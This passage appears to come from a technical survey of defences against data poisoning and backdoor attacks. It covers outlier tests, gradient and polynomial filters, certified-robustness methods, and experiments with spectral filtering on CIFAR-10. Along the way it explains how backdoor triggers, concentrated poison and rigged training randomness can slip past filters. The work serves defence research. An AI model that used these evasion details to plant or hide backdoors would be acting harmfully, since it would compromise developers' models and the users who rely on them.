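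### Conformal outlier tests

Cerioli and Farcomeni's p-values depend on the clean data being Gaussian, which is doubtful for a neural network's representations. *Conformal* tests replace that assumption with a reference sample of examples known to be clean. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out the method. The developer trains any scoring model on one part of the clean data and scores the other part, which contains n reference examples. The p-value of a new example is then

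(1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

With 999 reference images, a suspect image that scores higher than all of them gets a p-value of 0.1%. A clean image has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 5% or less, whatever the scoring model and the clean distribution. This follows from the same ranking argument that Lin and colleagues use to limit false alarms.

All the p-values depend on the same reference sample, so they are not independent. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values to test whether a data set contains any outliers, is no longer valid under this dependence. With large samples and three tested examples for every reference example, Fisher's test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

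#### How large the reference sample must be

With n reference examples, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a small reference sample may make it impossible to flag anything. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) gives a rule of thumb for testing m examples. To find about as many outliers as a test that uses the exact clean distribution, the developer needs at least m/(αk) reference examples, where k is the number of outliers that such a test would find. For 5,250 images and α = 5%, that is 420 reference images if k is 250, and 4,200 if k is 25. A developer who cannot assume any minimum number of outliers needs about 105,000, more than twice the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

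The false-alarm guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference samples, and a developer has just one. With 100 reference images and a threshold of 5%, one sample in twenty gives an actual false-alarm rate above 8.9%. With 1,000 reference images, that figure falls to about 6.2%. Bates and colleagues construct more conservative p-values that remain valid for all but a chosen share of reference samples, but these can detect fewer outliers.

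The guarantee also requires the scoring model to treat reference images and clean suspects alike. Filter-and-retrain defences usually violate this condition by training on the suspects alone, which may be why Lin and colleagues measured false-alarm rates as high as 31.2% at a 5% setting.

#### When the reference sample contains poison

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies outlier detection when the reference sample itself contains outliers. These usually have high scores, which makes the points being tested look less unusual. The test then raises fewer false alarms than it is set to allow, but it also misses more outliers.

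An adversary could instead plant reference examples with low scores, which would increase false alarms by a limited amount. With n₀ clean and n₁ planted reference examples, the formula that Bashari and colleagues derive implies a false-alarm rate of at most α(1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)). If 50 of 1,000 reference examples are planted, a 5% limit rises only to 5.3%. Planted examples with high scores may therefore be the more serious threat, since they help poisoned data evade detection.

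An obvious remedy is to delete the highest-scoring reference examples. Bashari and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 images as the clean data and images from six other collections as outliers. The reference sample contained 5% outliers, and the target false-alarm rate was 1%:

- **Leaving the outliers in** gave a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and the test found about half as many outliers as it would have with a clean reference sample.
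- **Deleting the top 5% of scores** raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%. This also removed clean images with high scores, so other clean images like them then seemed too extreme.
- **Checking the 50 highest scorers by hand** and deleting only the confirmed outliers gave a rate of 0.8%. The test found 79% more outliers than with the untreated sample.
- **Checking 50 random examples** and using only the clean ones as the reference sample found nothing, because the smallest possible p-value was about 2%.

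These outliers came from unrelated image collections, so the experiment did not test an adversary who designs poison to receive ordinary scores.

#### Who is in the reference sample

A 5% false-alarm rate for the whole class allows the test to flag every night-time image and no others. A developer could prevent this by testing night-time images only against night-time reference images. The 5% limit would then apply to night-time images separately, but the developer would have to identify that group in advance and collect a reference sample for it.

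*SAGE* (2026), a defence that compares training images with verified clean and poisoned examples, deleted about 180–220 clean images when the verified clean examples were balanced across classes. When they were drawn without regard to class, it deleted about 1,500–2,200, even in cases where it caught less poison.

### Which clean examples filters discard

There is little direct evidence on this question because evaluations of poison filters often report only the total clean loss and the overall accuracy after retraining. Tran and colleagues found that accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed between about 92% and 93% after filtering. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* likewise reports that removing 10% of CC3M had no significant effect on overall accuracy, and takes this as a sign that web data contains many noisy examples.

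Overall accuracy can hide damage to a small group. If night-time images made up 5% of one class in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, they would account for 50 of the 10,000 test images. A fall in accuracy on them from 90% to 44% would lower overall accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points, less than the variation among the networks Tran and colleagues retrained.

Tran and colleagues tested a mixed class by merging cats and dogs into "pets". Their filter still removed all the poison from that class in the tests they list. But the two groups were the same size, and they report no separate accuracy for cats and dogs, so the experiment doesn't show how the filter would affect a small group.

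Some of the discarded clean examples are hard to classify. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) describes a filter that rejected 3.4% of clean CIFAR-10 examples on average across five attacks. According to the paper, this did not noticeably reduce measured performance because the model misclassified most of these examples anyway. They could still be useful as training data, since a model may learn more from a difficult example than from another easy one.

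Unusual clean examples may also be at higher risk of being discarded. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters image-text pairs using six features, such as how often a phrase recurs and whether similar images have similar captions. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. Li and colleagues note that harmless but rare examples can also have extreme values on these features. In stress tests, the filter removed clean examples even from data with no poison.

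#### Minority classes and groups

Lin and colleagues measured how class imbalance affects twelve defences, including Tran and colleagues' filter. They shrank nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and ran ten attacks. Averaged over the ten attacks, Tran and colleagues' filter caught 43% of the poisoned images and deleted 6.5% of the clean ones when the largest class was twice the size of the others. At a ratio of 100 to 1, these figures were 24% and 7.6%.

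The results do not show which classes the deleted images came from. At a class imbalance of 100 to 1, the large class has 5,000 images and the nine small classes have 450 in total. Losing 7.6% of the clean images means losing about 410, which could be a small part of the large class or almost all of the small ones.

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) warns, without measuring the effect, that its own defence may be more likely to flag examples from minority classes. The defence looks for unusual changes in an example's loss during training, and these changes may be less stable in classes with little data.

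Research on outlier detection in general gives reasons to take the concern seriously, although it does not involve poison:

- In simulations in *FairOD* (2020), the smaller group's outlier scores rose as the difference in group size grew.
- *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) removed true outliers from one group and left the other unchanged. Every detector then flagged the first group at a rate above its true share of outliers, so more of its flags were false.
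- *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) examined face images and found many African Americans among the flagged outliers in a data set where they made up less than 15%. It suggests that the network used its limited capacity to represent more common features.

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) consider the same risk for a related filter, which removes unusual examples during privacy-preserving training to make it harder to tell whether a particular example was in the data. They report that the filter's uneven effect on minority groups is mild when the groups are large enough or the filter removes few examples.

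Filtering can also help the group on which a model does worst. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) removed outliers from the examples that a first model had misclassified, using a distance similar to the robust distances above. On MultiNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, accuracy improved for the worst-performing group, and the method flagged few or none of that group's examples. The paper suggests that some of the improvement came from removing mislabelled examples. On a second data set, FEVER, the removal mainly affected other groups.

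## Proofs about the model trained on the filtered data

Some filters come with a theorem about the retrained model itself, usually a bound on its average loss or error on clean inputs. A model can satisfy such a bound and still have a backdoor, because triggered inputs may contribute almost nothing to the average.

### Filtering gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, extend the filter from estimating a mean to training a model. Each training example has a *loss*, which measures how badly the model's current parameters fit that example. The *gradient* of the loss is a vector that lists how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters towards a *critical point*, where the average gradient is zero. Sever works as follows:

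1. Train the model on the current examples until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Apply one round of the filter for means to these vectors. If the filter stops without deleting anything, return the model. Otherwise, delete the examples it rejects and return to step 1.

Poison that has a large effect raises the variance of the gradients, just as it raises the variance of the data when estimating a mean. Estimating a mean is a special case of training a model, in which an example's loss is half its squared distance from the parameter vector w. The example's gradient is then w minus the example, the trained w is the ordinary mean, and Sever reduces to the filter loop for means.

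The theorem assumes that, at every parameter setting the learner might reach, the gradients of the clean examples have variance at most σ² in every direction and their average is within σ√ε of the true average gradient over the clean distribution. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns an approximate critical point of the true clean loss, meaning that no small permitted change in the parameters lowers that loss at a rate above γ plus a constant times σ√ε. Here γ is the tolerance of the training procedure.

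The proof considers two cases each time training finishes. If the gradients have high variance, the filter deletes at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones on average, by the same counting argument as before. If they have low variance, the average gradient of the kept examples is close to the true clean gradient. Training has just brought that average close to zero, so the true clean gradient is close to zero too.

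A neural network's loss has many critical points, not all of which are good models, and the theorem doesn't determine which one Sever finds. For a convex loss, where every local minimum is global, a corollary bounds the loss itself. If the permitted parameters lie within a region of radius r, the clean loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times (σ√ε + γ)r, roughly the remaining slope times the distance to the minimum. If the loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, the excess is of order (εσ² + γ²)/ξ. For mean estimation, this gives an error of order σ√ε, the best possible for data with bounded covariance.

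The bounds for classifiers are weaker. For the hinge and logistic losses, the excess is of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 5%, that is 0.47 before any constant factor, while a classifier that outputs zero for every input has a logistic loss of only 0.69.

These error bounds don't grow with the number of parameters, but the required sample size does. With σ = 1, it is at least of order d/ε for d parameters, or on the order of 20 million examples for a million parameters at ε = 5%. The version of Sever that Diakonikolas and colleagues used in their experiments also differs from the one in the theorem, because it deletes a fixed share of examples in each of a fixed number of rounds.

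### Poison that the model already fits

An example's gradient vanishes once the model fits it well enough, so Sever can miss poisoned examples that the model has learned to fit. For example, suppose training gives the traffic-sign classifier a weight of 2 on its shape feature, a weight of 4 on its sticker feature and a constant term of zero. The output is −2 for an ordinary stop sign and +2 for a speed-limit sign. For a stop sign with a sticker, it is −2 + 4 = +2, which matches the false label "speed limit".

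The hinge loss is zero whenever the output has the same sign as the label and a magnitude of at least one. Every example therefore has zero loss and zero gradient, including all 250 poisoned ones. Because the gradients don't vary, Sever deletes nothing and returns this classifier. The classifier satisfies the corollary because its clean loss is zero, the lowest possible value, but it still classifies every stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign.

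A neural network large enough to fit its entire training set can end up in the same position. Sever is more likely to work against poison that conflicts with the clean data, because the model cannot fit both. The tests of Sever on spam and drug-design data used this kind of poison, which was designed to raise the overall error.

### Filtering with polynomials

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) bounds the share of clean inputs that the trained model misclassifies. The labels are −1 and +1, and some unknown rule labels every clean example correctly. The adversary replaces an ε share of the examples. With high probability, the model's error on new clean inputs is at most 2ε + *a*, where the developer can make *a* as small as desired by using more data and computing time. At ε = 5%, the limit is 10%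 plus *a*.

A learner with unlimited computing power could achieve this without deleting anything. Suppose the adversary replaces 250 of 5,000 examples. The true rule then disagrees with at most 250 labels in the data set, so the rule with the fewest disagreements also has at most 250. That rule may be wrong on 250 of the surviving clean examples and all 250 that the adversary removed, for a total of 500, or 10% of the original 5,000. With enough data, its error on new inputs is about the same.

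Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is usually too slow. A faster method fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, then classifies each input by whether the polynomial's value exceeds a cut-off. But polynomials grow without limit far from the origin, so a single distant point can ruin the fit. Klivans and colleagues therefore filter the data first, using a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs.

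The filter searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average is small over the reference sample but large over the training data. It then deletes the training points where that polynomial is largest in absolute value. The developer sets a number R, and each deletion must remove at least R times as many points as the clean data would account for. Clean points therefore make up at most about 1/R of the deleted points, plus a small allowance. The filter stops when it finds no more such polynomials.

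### Why the remaining outliers do little harm to the average

Klivans and colleagues write that the filtered set "might still contain many outliers", but they prove that these outliers cannot disturb the polynomial fit much. They assume that some low-degree polynomial p closely approximates the true rule on clean data. The rule's value is always −1 or +1, so its square is always 1, and p² − 1 therefore averages close to zero over clean inputs. Since p² − 1 is also a low-degree polynomial, the filter ensures that its average over the kept points is small.

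Suppose that 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned points remain, and that p² − 1 averages at most 0.01 over all of them and sums to zero over the clean points. Then the squares of p at the poisoned points add up to at most 250 + 50 = 300, so the absolute value of p is at most about 17.3 at any one of them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of p at the poisoned points add up to at most 274.

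The poisoned labels add at most another 250 to the total absolute error. The poison therefore adds at most 524 to p's total error, or about 0.10 per example over the whole data set. The learner picks the polynomial with the smallest total error, so that polynomial's total error is no larger than p's. Its error on the clean examples must also be small, even if the filter removed no poison.

The filter can do more than the error bound requires. In the traffic-sign example, clean signs never have stickers, so the polynomial "a million times the sticker feature" is zero on the reference sample, and the filter deletes every example with a sticker. If clean signs occasionally have stickers, the theorem only guarantees that the number of stickered examples left after filtering is at most 4R times the number expected in a clean sample. For example, if one clean sign in 1,000 has a sticker and R is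 10, a clean sample of 5,000 signs would contain about five with stickers, but up to 200 could remain after filtering.

The theorem shows that such learning is possible, but the method is far from practical. For a rule that combines k linear conditions on d features with margin a, the running time is d raised to a power of order log(k)/a⁸, up to logarithmic factors. With a margin of 0.1, 1/a⁸ is 100 million.

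### Errors concentrated on one group

An error of 2ε can fall entirely on one group of clean data. Klivans and colleagues cite a proof that no learner can guarantee a smaller error in general. In the simplest hard case, the whole error falls on one such group. Suppose that 500 of 5,000 clean images show the same sign at night and look alike. The adversary replaces 250 of them (ε = 5%) with copies that have the opposite label. The learner now has 250 images with each label and cannot tell which are genuine. If it guesses wrong, it misreads every night-time image of that sign, and its overall error is 10%, or 2ε.

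An adversary can do more harm when it knows which input the model will have to classify. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) finds the best achievable error when the adversary can choose the poison after seeing a test input drawn from the clean distribution. If some rule in the model class fits the clean data perfectly, that error is of order Dε, where D is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination.

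The factor D appears because the adversary can concentrate the poison. Suppose the data consists of ten groups of 500 images, and the model must learn each group's label separately. If the adversary can replace 250 images, that is 5% of the data but half of one group. The adversary knows which group the test input belongs to before choosing which images to replace, so all the poison can go there.

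*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where no rule fits the clean data perfectly. The smallest increase in error that a learner can guarantee is then about √(Dε), up to logarithmic factors. For D = 1 and ε = 5%, that is 22 percentage points, ignoring constants. The learner must choose its rule at random, favouring rules with fewer mistakes, because Hanneke and colleagues proved that an adversary can at least double the best achievable error of any deterministic learner. The guarantee for the randomised learner holds even if the adversary sees its random numbers in advance.

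### Triggered inputs have almost no weight

In all of these results, the adversary changes the training data but not the test input. A backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to the test input, which may take it outside the clean distribution. Suppose one clean sign in 10,000 has a yellow sticker. A model that gives the attacker's label to every sign with a sticker then has an error rate on clean signs at most 0.01 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. A 10% bound on the clean error doesn't rule out this backdoor, and even a 0.1% bound wouldn't.

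Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this observation into a condition for backdoors to exist in two-class problems where triggers leave an input's true label unchanged. They define the *memorization capacity* of a learning problem as the number of separate regions outside the clean data that a model can label in any combination while still classifying clean inputs correctly. A backdoor attack exists if this capacity, counted over the regions that the allowed triggers can reach, is at least one. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success.

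The sticker example has spare capacity because the sticker feature is never present in clean signs, so the model can give it any weight. In general, if clean data occupies only s of d dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the clean data lies. If the clean data instead fills a solid convex region on both sides of the boundary, linear classifiers with no constant term have zero capacity, because any change to the classifier would also change its output on some clean inputs.

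The number of poisoned examples that the attack needs depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples. If 250 are enough in a data set of 5,000, then by the theorem they are also enough in one of five million, where they make up 0.005%. The bound of 2ε on the clean error is then 0.01%, yet the backdoor still works. This assumes that the learner fits all the training data perfectly, including the poisoned examples.

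Klivans and colleagues prove a further bound for data sets in which poisoned examples may outnumber clean ones, under a stronger assumption about polynomial approximation. The clean error is at most the number of mistakes that the best rule makes on the whole data set, divided by the number of clean examples, plus a small margin. If one rule fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, as in a successful backdoor attack, it makes no mistakes, so the bound is close to zero.

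### Stopping before the network learns the trigger

Wang and colleagues prove a corollary that does cover triggered inputs. It applies to a two-layer network with more parameters than it needs to fit the data, trained by gradient descent for a limited number of steps. The data must fall into tight clusters. Gradient descent fits the main label of each cluster first and the exceptions later. A stop sign with a small sticker still lies close to other stop signs, so its false label is an exception in their cluster. If training stops early enough, the network has not yet learned that label.

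The paper prints the limit on contamination as 1/4(L − 1), where L is the number of classes. This presumably means 1/(4(L − 1)), which is 2.8% for ten classes, since the other reading, (L − 1)/4, would exceed 100%. Below this limit, the network labels a test input correctly, with or without the trigger, with probability at least about 1 − 3/M, where M is the number of clusters (97% for 100 clusters).

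Filtering helps by bringing the contamination below the limit, and Wang and colleagues use their separate theorem on remaining poison to establish this. But clean labels must dominate within each cluster as well as overall. In a data set of 100 clusters with 500 images each, 250 poisoned images make up only 0.5% of the total, but they make up a third of a single cluster if they all resemble the same kind of stop sign.

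The permitted number of training steps includes an unspecified constant, so a developer can't calculate when to stop. Wang and colleagues stop when accuracy on the target class levels off. In their tests on handwritten characters, when 3% of clients were malicious, the network reached 99% accuracy on its main task while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. When 25% were malicious, the network learned the backdoor first, so stopping early would not have helped.

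### When filtering and robust training are equivalent

Manoj and Blum also prove the near-equivalence between filtering out backdoored examples and training a backdoor-resistant classifier. They use a *robust loss*, which counts an example as wrong if any allowed trigger, or no trigger at all, makes the classifier give the wrong label. Their results need several conditions:

- The learner knows the full set of allowed triggers, and these don't change the true label of clean inputs.
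- Some classifier in the model class labels every clean input correctly.
- The robust loss has a finite VC dimension, and the clean sample is large enough for the loss on the sample to match the loss on new inputs.
- The learner can find the classifier with the lowest robust loss, which may take too long in practice.

In one direction, suppose that poison makes up at most a third of the data, that a filter keeps all but a small share e of the clean examples, and that some classifier has a robust loss of order e on the filtered data. Then the classifier with the lowest robust loss on the filtered data also has a robust loss of order e on new inputs. The filter may leave some poison behind, as long as the remaining poison doesn't prevent a low robust loss.

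In the traffic-sign example, robust training works even without filtering. The true rule ignores stickers and is wrong only on the 250 poisoned examples, so its robust loss is 5%. A classifier with the backdoor fits those 250 examples but misclassifies every clean stop sign once a sticker is added, so its robust loss is about 50% if half of the signs are stop signs. Plain training measures loss without adding stickers, so it favors the classifier with the backdoor.

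The other direction turns a robust learner into a filter. Poison may make up at most a sixth of the data, and the learner must cope with twice the actual contamination. The procedure has four steps:

1. Minimise the robust loss on the full data set. If the result is low enough, return the data unfiltered.
2. Otherwise, split the data at random into two halves and train a robust classifier on each.
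3. Use each classifier to label the other half, and delete the examples whose given labels it disagrees with.
4. Minimise the robust loss on what remains.

If the procedure gets past the first step, the proof limits how many poisoned examples remain and how many clean ones are deleted. With 5,000 clean examples, 250 poisoned ones, and a robust learner with 1% error, the filter leaves at most 15 poisoned examples and deletes at most 105 clean ones. These limits hold with probability at least 65% if the robust learner fails at most 5% of the time. They require a learner that already resists the backdoor, and obtaining one is the hard part.

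Under the same theory, a high robust loss after training suggests that the data contains poison. Manoj and Blum tested this on images of handwritten digits. With 5% to 30% poison, ordinary training produced a backdoor that worked essentially every time, whereas approximate robust training kept the backdoor's success rate at 5% or below. The robust training loss rose from 9% without poison to 13% at 5% poison and 41% at 30% poison. A developer would probably notice a loss of 41%, but might mistake the rise to 13% for ordinary variation.

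### A backdoor with no poisoned data

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a developer who hires an outside company to train a classifier. One of their constructions uses *random Fourier features*, a method that applies randomly chosen wave functions to the input and trains a simple classifier on the results. The company runs the training algorithm faithfully on the developer's data but draws the random numbers from a distribution it has secretly rigged.

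The rigged numbers give the company a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. Even if the developer inspects the data, the random numbers and every weight, no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, assuming that a certain problem related to lattice cryptography is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral filters would therefore fail to detect the backdoor. A perfect filter would correctly find no poisoned examples, and retraining with the same rigged numbers would reproduce the backdoor.

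This attacker has more power than a data poisoner. A developer who trains the model with trustworthy random numbers is safe from this construction. A developer who hires a company to train the model could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them, although producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to each input before classifying it. This can disrupt the backdoor if the developer knows how large the attacker's alterations can be, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger alterations.

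### Certificates that leave the poison in place

Another group of methods guarantees individual predictions without finding or deleting poisoned examples. The simplest method splits the training data into many parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each part and takes a majority vote. An added example falls into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose that 1,000 models vote on an image, with 700 votes for "stop" and 200 for "speed limit". Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from the first label to the second, which narrows the gap by two. After 249 such changes "stop" still leads by 451 to 449, so if an attacker added up to 249 examples to the training data, the ensemble would have made the same prediction without them. This guarantee applies to the exact image being classified, with or without a sticker. As Hanneke and colleagues note about their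 own certificates, a stable prediction may still be wrong.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. Splitting 50,000 images into 1,000 parts leaves 50 images for each model. To protect a prediction against 250 added images, the developer needs more than 500 parts, even if every model votes the same way.

*Randomised subsampling* instead trains each model on a small random sample of the data. If 250 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a sample of k images, drawn with replacement, contains no poison with probability 0.995ᵏ. Poison can affect only the votes of models whose samples contain it, so the winning label is safe if its lead, as a share of all votes, is more than twice the share of such models. The table applies this simple argument and ignores the error from training only a finite number of models.

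| Images per model | Models that see no poison | Lead needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 19 percentage points |
| 50 | 78% | 44 percentage points |
| 100 | 61% | 79 percentage points |
| 200 | 37% | no certificate possible |

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines subsampling with random noise in the training images, the labels and the test image. A certificate then covers any attack that stays within four limits: the number of training examples altered, and the size of the changes to their features, to their labels and to the test image. An attacker within these limits cannot change a certified prediction, even by both poisoning the training data and adding a trigger to the test image. A vote over models trained on separate parts of the training data doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't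 account for how the trigger affects models trained on clean data.

Rose and Oprea calculate the certificates by bounding how much an attack can change the distribution of the noisy, subsampled data. Their bounds use *f-divergences*, which measure the difference between distributions and include total variation distance. The method lets a developer combine different kinds of noise and different limits on the attacker without deriving a new proof each time. It assumes that the attacker replaces examples and doesn't add or remove any.

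*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single model and the ordinary training procedure. It expresses the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Solving this problem exactly gives the most harmful attack that the limits allow. If that attack fails, the model is safe, and if it succeeds, the developer has a working example. Earlier methods of this type overestimate the attacker's influence at each training step, so they may fail to certify a safe model.

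Exact solutions take so much computation that Sosnin and colleagues find them only for small linear models. Each certificate applies to only one random seed and one order of the training examples, with every poisoned example in the same position as the one it replaces. The attacker may know the seed but can change only the data, so the certificate does not cover attacks that rig the random numbers, such as the one Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

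## Experiments that count removed poison and retrain the model

For ordinary neural networks, the evidence that filtering removes a backdoor is mostly experimental. Experimenters plant the poison themselves, so they can count how many poisoned examples a filter removes. They can then retrain the model and see whether the trigger still works.

### Pixel triggers and a single round of deletion

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on CIFAR-10. Each trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L, with a random colour and position. For each attack, they added 250 or 500 triggered images from one class to the training set, labelled as another class. After one round of deletion and retraining, they tested the network on 1,000 triggered images.

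The table shows four of the runs with 250 poisoned images. The last column gives the share of the same triggered images that a network trained on clean data assigns to the target class.

| Target class | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
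| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat (a different source class) | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The attack success rate in the last row is 8.3%, but a clean network makes the same mistake almost as often because it confuses the two classes. Without this comparison, the 8.3% would look like a surviving backdoor.

In 18 runs with 250 poisoned images each, the filter removed every poisoned image in nine runs and left at least two in five runs. In each of those five, the backdoor had worked on less than 90% of triggered images before the filtering and retraining. Apparently, a backdoor that the network learns less well leaves a weaker trace in the network's representations. After retraining, the attack's success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the clean network's rate.

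These are good results, but the separation lemma doesn't explain them, because the clean and poisoned means in the two attacks with published statistics were closer together than the lemma requires.

Tran and colleagues report results for the layer at which the filter removed the most poison on average. A developer could not choose the layer this way, because doing so requires knowing which images are poisoned. However, they say the filter worked at many of the later layers.

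### Smaller doses and divided triggers

Hayase and colleagues repeated the test with fewer poisoned images and with attacks designed to weaken the trace. In most of their tests, the poisoned images were pictures of trucks labelled "deer". In the *three-way* attack, they divided these pictures into three groups, marked each group with a different pixel, and used all three pixels together at test time. This spreads the poison over several directions, while the filter of Tran and colleagues examines only one. A *periodic* attack instead adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image.

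The table compares that filter, here called the spectral filter, with SPECTRE, which first whitens the representations with a robust covariance estimate. Each method deleted 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Success, no defence | Removed by spectral filter | Success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
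| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |
| Three-way pixel | 500 | 99% | 147 | 97% | 486 | 0% |
| Three-way pixel | 125 | 62% | 0 | 35% | 122 | 0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 98% | 19 | 98% | 493 | 0.4% |

Another table in the paper gives 490 poisoned images removed, instead of 486, for the three-way attack with 500 images. By either count, SPECTRE left at least ten poisoned images in the data, and the backdoor still disappeared.

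The spectral filter did much worse in Hayase and colleagues' tests than in the original tests by Tran and colleagues, even against one-pixel triggers. In the original tests on the same kind of network, the filter never left more than seven of 500 poisoned images in place. Hayase and colleagues tried nine further pairs of classes, each with 500 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, and the filter removed between 195 and 491 of them. Attack success fell below 5% for only three of the nine pairs. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and closely matched networks, so the difference is hard to explain.

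#### What the whitening contributes

Hayase and colleagues tested robust whitening by leaving out parts of the method. Of 500 three-way poisoned images, the method removed 153 without whitening, 336 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 490 when it used the robust estimate. Robust estimation therefore helped, even though the class had only 5,000 images, far fewer than the covariance estimation theorem requires.

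It didn't help against every attack. For one attack, Hayase and colleagues slightly altered correctly labelled images of deer to make them harder to classify, and added a small pattern as the trigger. When they planted 125 of these images, whitening with either covariance caught all of them.

The theorem by Wang and colleagues on remaining poison covers only a version of SPECTRE that scores images along a single direction. In the one-pixel test with 500 poisoned images, filtering with that score left 118 of them in the data, while filtering with the full score, which combines many directions, left none.

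### Why attack success can rise after filtering

In a test with 125 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger, the spectral filter removed only clean deer images, and the attack's success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of clean data.

Deleting clean images could strengthen a backdoor in two ways. One is by making the poison a larger share of the class. The filter deleted about 187 clean images, which raised the poisoned share from 2.44% to 2.53%, the same increase as adding about five poisoned images to the original class. Going from 125 to 250 poisoned images raised attack success from 63% to 89%, or about 0.2 percentage points per image, so five more would add roughly one point, far too little to explain a rise of 20 points.

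The other possibility is that the choice of deleted images matters. The highest-scoring deer are unusual, for example in their pose or setting. Without them, the network may learn a narrower range of deer features and rely more on the pixel. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Chance may explain much of the rise. Each network starts from random weights, and 125 images are close to the smallest number that plants this backdoor, so small differences between training runs could change attack success a lot. The same filter removed no poison from the three-way attack with 125 images, yet attack success fell from 62% to 35%. In three other pairs of classes where it removed none of the 125 one-pixel images, attack success changed by less than one percentage point, although it was already above 90% and could not rise much. In a fourth pair it fell from 76% to 67%, but the table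 gives the same undefended figures for this pair as for another, so the 76% may be a copying error.

Someone could settle the question by retraining several times and comparing the filter with deleting the same number of clean images at random. Li and colleagues ran controls for TraceGuard, their filter for image-text data, that matched the number of deletions, to separate the effect of choosing the right examples from the effect of deleting more.

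A defence's results can vary widely between runs. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, ran several defences five times each on CIFAR-10. Against one attack, Harvey, an earlier defence, had an average attack success rate of 40%, with a standard deviation of 51 points. It must have removed the backdoor almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others, so any single run would have been misleading.

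### Similar counts, different models

Two filtered data sets can contain the same amount of poison and still produce very different models. The next table shows SPECTRE's results on three pairs of classes, each with 500 three-way images.

| Source and target class | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane to truck | 126 | 58% |
| Bird to dog | 125 | 10% |
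| Frog to bird | 200 | 5% |

The frog attack left the most poison and did the least harm. Nothing in the counts would have predicted this.

SPECTRE also failed on some smaller attacks. It removed none of 125 three-way images when the source was deer and the target was automobiles, and only one when the source was dogs and the target was cats. In the second case, attack success was 53% without a defence and 67% after filtering. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer that the filter examines.

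Zhao and Wressnegger report both the poison left after filtering and the attack's success rate after retraining, for a different kind of filter that chooses which images to keep. The filter adds up the model's uncertainty about each image over many rounds of training and keeps the images with the highest totals, because models quickly become confident about triggered images. From CIFAR-10 data with 5% poison, it kept about 55% of the images. For two attacks, almost the same share of the kept images was poisoned, 0.19% and 0.20%, or between 50 and 60 images. After retraining, these attacks had success rates of 3.0% and 0.9%. For the most successful attack, 0.54% of the kept images were poisoned, about 150 images, and the success rate was 5.7%.

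The method discards almost half of the training set, yet average accuracy on clean images was 94.4%, the same as without a defence. On this data set, at least, removing many clean training images did little damage to overall accuracy.

#### Retraining from the compromised model

The outcome also depends on how the developer retrains the model. Tran and colleagues start again from random weights. Continuing to train the compromised model on the filtered data takes less compute, but the backdoor can survive.

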